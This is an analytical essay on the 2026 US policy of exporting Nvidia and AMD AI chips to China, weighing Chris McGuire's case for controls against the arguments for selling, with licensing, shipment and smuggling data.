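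Three million chips was far too high a figure for 2026. The export rule of January 2026 capped sales to China at half of American sales of each chip. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a think-tank brief, estimated that American customers had bought a little under 2 million H200s and comparable AMD chips in the previous year, which put the cap at about 890,000. CNAS (2026), another think tank, estimated that this was more than twice what Chinese factories would produce in 2026. By Epoch AI's later and higher estimate for Huawei, the cap and Chinese production would be about equal. The US approved nearly 900,000 chips in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If all of them arrived, China would gain roughly an extra year of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate, a large gain but much smaller than the one McGuire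 projected.

### American models and data centers abroad

McGuire expects Chinese developers to turn extra chips into better models. At the December briefing he put Chinese models several months behind American ones, and said that with unlimited computing power DeepSeek and others could get much closer to the best models and might even release some that are equally good. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint. McGuire calculates that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each received a quarter of the 3 million H200s and each put its share in one place, each would have a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

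McGuire does not estimate how many months China would gain, but a rough estimate is possible. The computing power used for leading training runs is growing about fourfold a year. If each lab's resources followed its country's total, an 11-fold deficit would put Chinese labs about 20 months behind, and a fourfold deficit about a year. B30A sales at the 26 percent level would then shorten the delay by eight or nine months. The true gain might be smaller, because McGuire put the delay in 2025 at only several months. The American lead in installed supercomputers was about fivefold that year, which by the same method implies a delay of more than a year.

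He also fears that China would start building AI data centers in other countries. He wrote in December 2025 that there was no evidence that a Chinese company owned and ran even one large AI cluster outside China. With more chips, he argued, Chinese cloud companies could offer cheap, subsidized data centers to developing countries. They could equip these with American chips, or keep the American chips in China and export Huawei's.

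Six months later, in Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), McGuire said Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell chips, "very likely at scale". US rules had allowed their foreign subsidiaries to buy the chips without a license until new guidance closed the gap. This supports his view that Chinese companies would build abroad if they could get the hardware. It also means the ban he was defending had protected American dominance of foreign data centers less well than he had thought. The Institute's scenarios do not count such purchases as Chinese, so they overstate the lead the US would have kept by refusing to sell.

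### Chips for American buyers

Every AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, time on TSMC's production lines and advanced packaging, and all three were scarce. B30As would have competed with B300s for them. Since a B30A is half a B300, every two sold to China could mean one B300 fewer for someone else, and the Institute for Progress thought Nvidia could easily switch production between the two. If supply were fixed, selling China 26 percent of Nvidia's output would leave American buyers with about 850,000 fewer B300-equivalents, a 16 percent reduction. Selling China 45 percent would reduce American buyers' supply by 28 percent.

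These losses matter more to American companies than to the national ratio. At the 26 percent level, fixed supply lowers the lead only from 4.0 to 3.3, and most of the damage to the lead comes from China's gains.

McGuire told the December briefing that the market was very short of supply, but he treated a loss to American buyers as something to watch for. His colleague Rush Doshi went further and said that each chip sold to China was potentially one fewer for the US. Conditions in 2026 seem to have supported Doshi's view, at least for a time. In April, *Secure Line Readout* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, described computing power as "a sellers' market".

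The January rule tried to address this by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay or reduce supply for American customers. CNAS considered its safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Hopper chips, such as the H200, pose a slightly different problem from the B30A. Institute for Progress researchers noted that a silicon wafer yields less computing power, and probably less profit, when Nvidia uses it for Hoppers. Diverting wafers to H200s would therefore shrink the world's total supply of computing power, but Nvidia would have less reason to do it.

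### Military uses

McGuire places the controls in an older tradition. The US never let the Soviet Union have its best supercomputers, he told the December briefing, and Nvidia now in effect sells "supercomputers in a box". In his ChinaTalk interview, he named three areas in which computing power could affect the military balance:

- **Logistics and decision-making.** The US can strike anywhere in the world within a day partly because it is so experienced at positioning tankers and supplies. If AI can automate this planning, China could acquire the skill without the experience.
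- **Cyber operations.** AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in an opponent's systems could quickly change the course of a battle.
- **Autonomous systems.** Thousands of drones working together would need to query AI models constantly. Some of that work could run on the drones, but where they can communicate with a base, it would need very large data centers.

Iain Boyd, who directs a national security center at the University of Colorado, told the magazine Domino Theory that faster computers also make the design of missiles and drones quicker, cheaper and more accurate.

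B30A sales could help China's military even if it bought none of the chips itself. McGuire calls a country's chips "an aggregate AI chip pool." If Chinese companies use Nvidia chips for commercial work, Huawei's chips become available to the military. A rule that bars only military buyers would not prevent this.

The same argument makes the military benefit of the controls harder to measure. McGuire grants that China could put its military first and take chips from commercial users. A moderate shortage would then hurt Chinese companies long before it hurt the military. The controls would limit the military only if its needs grew large enough to compete with those of the rest of the economy, as they might with big fleets of drones. McGuire expects those needs to grow. He also points out that in a conflict the US could cut off chips that China rents through American cloud companies, but could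 not take back chips it had sold.

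## The arguments for selling and McGuire's replies

### Keeping China dependent on Nvidia

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the export controls had failed. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50, and that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers the drive and the government support to develop faster.

His argument rests largely on software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips is slow and unreliable. As long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, few have a reason to switch. Huawei then loses income and the engineers who would have found and fixed the faults in its software.

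McGuire replies that Beijing will make sure Huawei sells every chip it produces, whatever Nvidia sells. American chips would therefore add to China's total without replacing anything. Two other speakers at CFR's December 2025 briefing supported him. Jessica Brandt, a CFR senior fellow, said Beijing had committed itself to domestic chips long ago for strategic reasons, so neither selling nor renting it chips would change its course. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that flooding China's market to drive out Chinese competitors had failed with every other product for 20 or 30 years.

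McGuire is right only if Huawei's sales are limited by supply rather than demand. That was the case in 2026, when the company admitted that its supply could not keep up. Chinese buyers were also paying high prices for Nvidia's older chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university's October purchase of two H200s at 437,350 yuan (roughly $60,000) each. By the end of that month, the quoted price of an eight-chip server had about tripled in a year.

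Beijing's import restrictions are harder for McGuire to explain. Beijing restricted H200 imports in 2026 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. It had little reason to keep the chips out if they could not hurt domestic chipmakers. Perhaps Huawei can sell all its chips even if Nvidia's are available, but its software improves only if engineers have to use it. In that case, Huang is partly right that sales would slow Huawei over several years. But Nvidia cannot make China dependent on its chips if Beijing blocks them.

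McGuire would rather slow Huawei by restricting the machines that make chips. He told the briefing that the US had to restrict its own chips first, because allies asked why they should restrict their equipment when the US had not restricted its chips. If he is right, selling advanced chips could help Chinese chipmakers, since the Netherlands and Japan would have less reason to hold back their machines. The MATCH Act, which McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would ban exports of all ASML immersion lithography machines to China. These are a generation older than the extreme ultraviolet machines China already cannot buy.

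Horowitz opposed the H200 decision but offered the best defense of it he could think of. He said that if competition in AI is a marathon lasting a generation, the export of any one chip is not necessarily critical. McGuire suggested that selling would also be logical if AI turned out not to matter much, though he noted that the administration's other AI policies assume the opposite. McGuire's own case assumes that a lead of a year or two in this decade matters a lot, which can't be confirmed or refuted with chip production figures.

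### Spreading American technology

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wanted American technology to be used as widely as possible. Adam Segal, the briefing's moderator, summed up this approach as "flood the zone". Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, similarly told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the US is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

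McGuire called Sacks's goal of spreading American technology "completely the right approach" and disagreed only about what counts as American technology. To McGuire, it means American chips in American clouds running American models. The Chinese equivalent would be Huawei chips in Alibaba's cloud running DeepSeek's models. Selling Nvidia chips to Alibaba would strengthen the Chinese cloud and the Chinese models, and so help a competitor to the system Sacks wanted to spread. Rush Doshi compared the argument for selling to wanting the nuclear revolution to run on American uranium. He said China's factories already make the world's phones and computers, and the chips would supply what the country lacks.

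An advocate of selling could answer that supplying only the chips, with China supplying the cloud and the models, is better for the US than supplying nothing. If Alibaba builds a data center in Brazil with Nvidia chips, the US can refuse to supply the next batch. This answer would be good if Huawei had enough chips to fill the data center instead. But McGuire pointed out in December 2025 that China was not yet exporting its own chips, clouds and models as a package, and Huawei still cannot meet demand at home. For now, the main effect of refusing to sell Blackwell is that Chinese companies build fewer data centers. If Huawei's production grows enough to supply foreign customers, McGuire's reply will be weaker.

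His three layers are also less tightly connected than he suggests. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an American cloud company can run them on American chips, and chip export controls don't prevent this.

Huang also told the committee that the US should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. McGuire could agree with that, but Huang's standard is easy to meet. In the Institute for Progress's model, the US would still acquire about four times as much computing power as China after B30A sales at the 26 percent level. McGuire wants the lead to be as large as possible, so the two men disagree mainly about how far ahead the US needs to be.

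### Revenue and bargaining power

Selling the B30A could have brought Nvidia about $52 billion in revenue in a year, based on the reported price of $22,500 and the 2.3 million chips in the 26 percent scenario. The company could have spent some of that on designing better chips. Trump made a version of this argument when he approved the H200, saying that the sales would support American jobs.

Doshi replied that Nvidia could earn the money without selling to China, because the same Taiwanese factories make the chips for both countries and American customers would have bought whatever China did not. Nvidia's results since then fit his account. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier, and licensed chip sales to China made up $2.4 billion of that, or 2 percent. Doshi's argument depends on supply being short. If Nvidia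 could make extra chips for China without taking any from other customers, those sales would add to its revenue.

The government's share is small too. Washington charges a 25 percent tariff on H200s that pass through the US on their way to China, which would raise at most about $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales. Brandt thought the tariff might do harm, because foreign buyers want to see American technology companies as independent of the US government.

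McGuire objects to how the current administration evaluates these sales. He told the briefing that earlier administrations judged them by their effect on national security, while this one treats them as commercial transactions and assumes that whatever is good for American companies is good for the country.

On bargaining power, McGuire warned in October 2025 that Washington would be trading its best technology for soybeans. But according to Doshi, China had already agreed to buy the soybeans, and the US approved the H200 weeks later without getting anything in return. He said the US also got nothing for approving the H20, which China had not asked for. AsiaOne instead describes the H200 arrangement as an agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated, but it mentions no Chinese concession, so Doshi seems to be right on the available evidence.

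Chips could still be useful in bargaining despite one bad bargain. China had used its control of rare earths to make the administration back down on tariffs, and a president facing that pressure might reasonably want something to offer. Horowitz thought Trump could reimpose the controls if China broke the trade deal, but doing so would affect only future shipments.

Brandt preferred renting computing power to China through American cloud companies, which could charge for it and cut it off at any time. Each renewal would also be another chance to negotiate. But the administration later restricted such rentals, in November 2026.

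### What Beijing did with the H200

If China does not want American chips, a ban costs the US little and protects little. China seemed not to want the H20, since Beijing told companies not to buy it after Washington allowed the sales. Doshi thought Beijing was bargaining by turning down a chip it could nearly match so that Nvidia would lobby for permission to sell a better one. Within months the US offered the H200, "all on the power of no", as he put it. He expected China to buy many H200s while making the process painful enough to get something even better. Horowitz expected China to try for Blackwell next.

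In January 2026, the press reported that Beijing had approved some H200 imports, and the US went on to license sales to about ten Chinese companies. Yet when BIS, the export control office, listed the approved sales on 11 May, it marked them all as not shipped. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the list public in November. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, slightly more than the 3 million H200s in McGuire's projection, and BIS had approved 879,868. The largest approvals appear in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026):

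| Chinese buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

McGuire called it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies had received over 30 percent of the chips sent to China. That percentage is correct for chips approved for purchase, rather than chips received. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the list, and together they were approved to buy 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) also notes that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

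Far fewer chips arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Other large internet companies later got similar numbers. Each company's American license covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

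Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of the total. Its licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, enough for 44,000 to 60,000 H200s at their reported 2025 price of $40,000 to $55,000 each. In the previous quarter, H200 sales to China were less than 1 percent of $89 billion in data center revenue, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. At the same prices, that adds at most 22,000 chips. So Nvidia had probably delivered fewer than 100,000 H200s by late October, unless it charged China much less than the 2025 price. How many chips AMD delivered is unknown.

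AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports a much larger number, citing two unnamed people who put the stock of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because if Nvidia had already booked the sales, it would have received only about $4,000 a chip. The figure is also higher than the number of Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May, which was at most 580,000 after subtracting AMD's share. Either most of the chips were still unsold or the sources overestimated.

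On 17 November, Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It did not explain why.

Eighty thousand H200s have about a tenth of the computing power that Huawei is likely to produce in 2026. So most of the harm McGuire predicted from the H200 decision had not happened by December 2026, mainly because of Beijing's restrictions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, called the shipments "a rounding error" compared with the market. But if Beijing released 600,000 chips from Hong Kong, China would immediately gain computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for a year.

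The evidence only partly supports Doshi's theory. China did not buy many H200s, and holding back for a year has not gotten it Blackwell chips. But the prices make it clear that Chinese companies want the chips, so "China does not want them" could only be true of the government. Beijing seems to be rationing imports, letting its leading companies have enough to stay competitive while it protects Huawei's market.

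Beijing might have rationed the B30A less strictly, because Huawei is further from matching that chip. If Washington had approved the B30A, Beijing could have decided how many to import, within any limit Washington set, and raised its quota whenever Huawei fell short. Given McGuire's aims, that is a good reason to keep the ban even if China would buy few at first.

### Smuggling and other leaks

Huang used to say he was certain that Nvidia's chips were not reaching China illegally, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). On 3 December, however, he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written statement he added that no company could stop smuggling alone. Critics of the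 controls conclude that a ban does not work and that the US may as well sell openly, while McGuire thinks the government should close the gaps in the controls.

Some of the gaps were legal. For example, the foreign subsidiaries could buy Blackwell chips, and until November 2026 there was no limit on renting computing power abroad.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, may involve lawbreaking. McGuire, citing the New York Times, writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore entity. Three weeks before the transfer, the US had barred sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Nvidia reportedly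 put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

McGuire sees "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia. Investigators have yet to determine whether Megaspeed was a front for Chinese buyers and, if so, whether Nvidia knew. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He did not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed received, which McGuire considers the most important fact to establish.

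There are similar doubts about the licensed sales. Nvidia's H200 applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix. Mast, the House committee's chairman, calls them fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. Reporters found their offices empty, according to Inquisitr, and neither firm answered questions from CNBC. The committee also said that every Nvidia and AMD application listed the risk of diversion as low. If Mast is right, a legal channel gives smugglers another way to get chips, which counts against the critics' remedy.

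The value of a leaky ban depends on how the leaks compare with the sales it prevents. ChinaTalk's estimates of China's smuggled and rented computing power add up to between 390,000 and 580,000 B300-equivalents, depending on whether the conversion uses TPP or 16-bit speed. The 26 percent scenario for B30A sales would have given China 1.13 million in one year, two to three times what it had gained from smuggling and renting in all the years before. ChinaTalk's total may not include Blackwell chips that subsidiaries bought abroad, and nobody has published a reliable count of these purchases, but they would have to be very large to make the ban pointless.

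By the same figures, rental was more than twice as big a leak as smuggling, so the limit on renting may be the most valuable part of the BIS rule of 16 November 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the limit in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed a gap that China had used for years.

The rule requires licenses for five more countries and restores Biden-era restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. McGuire says the government had not been fully enforcing those restrictions, and how much the new ones achieve will depend on enforcement. BIS told reporters that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, which suggests the White House no longer trusted BIS to manage the problem alone.

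McGuire says at least one gap remains, because American law does not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. One such firm is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Aivres had been a main supplier to Megaspeed, and McGuire thinks it may have kept supplying the company after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list.
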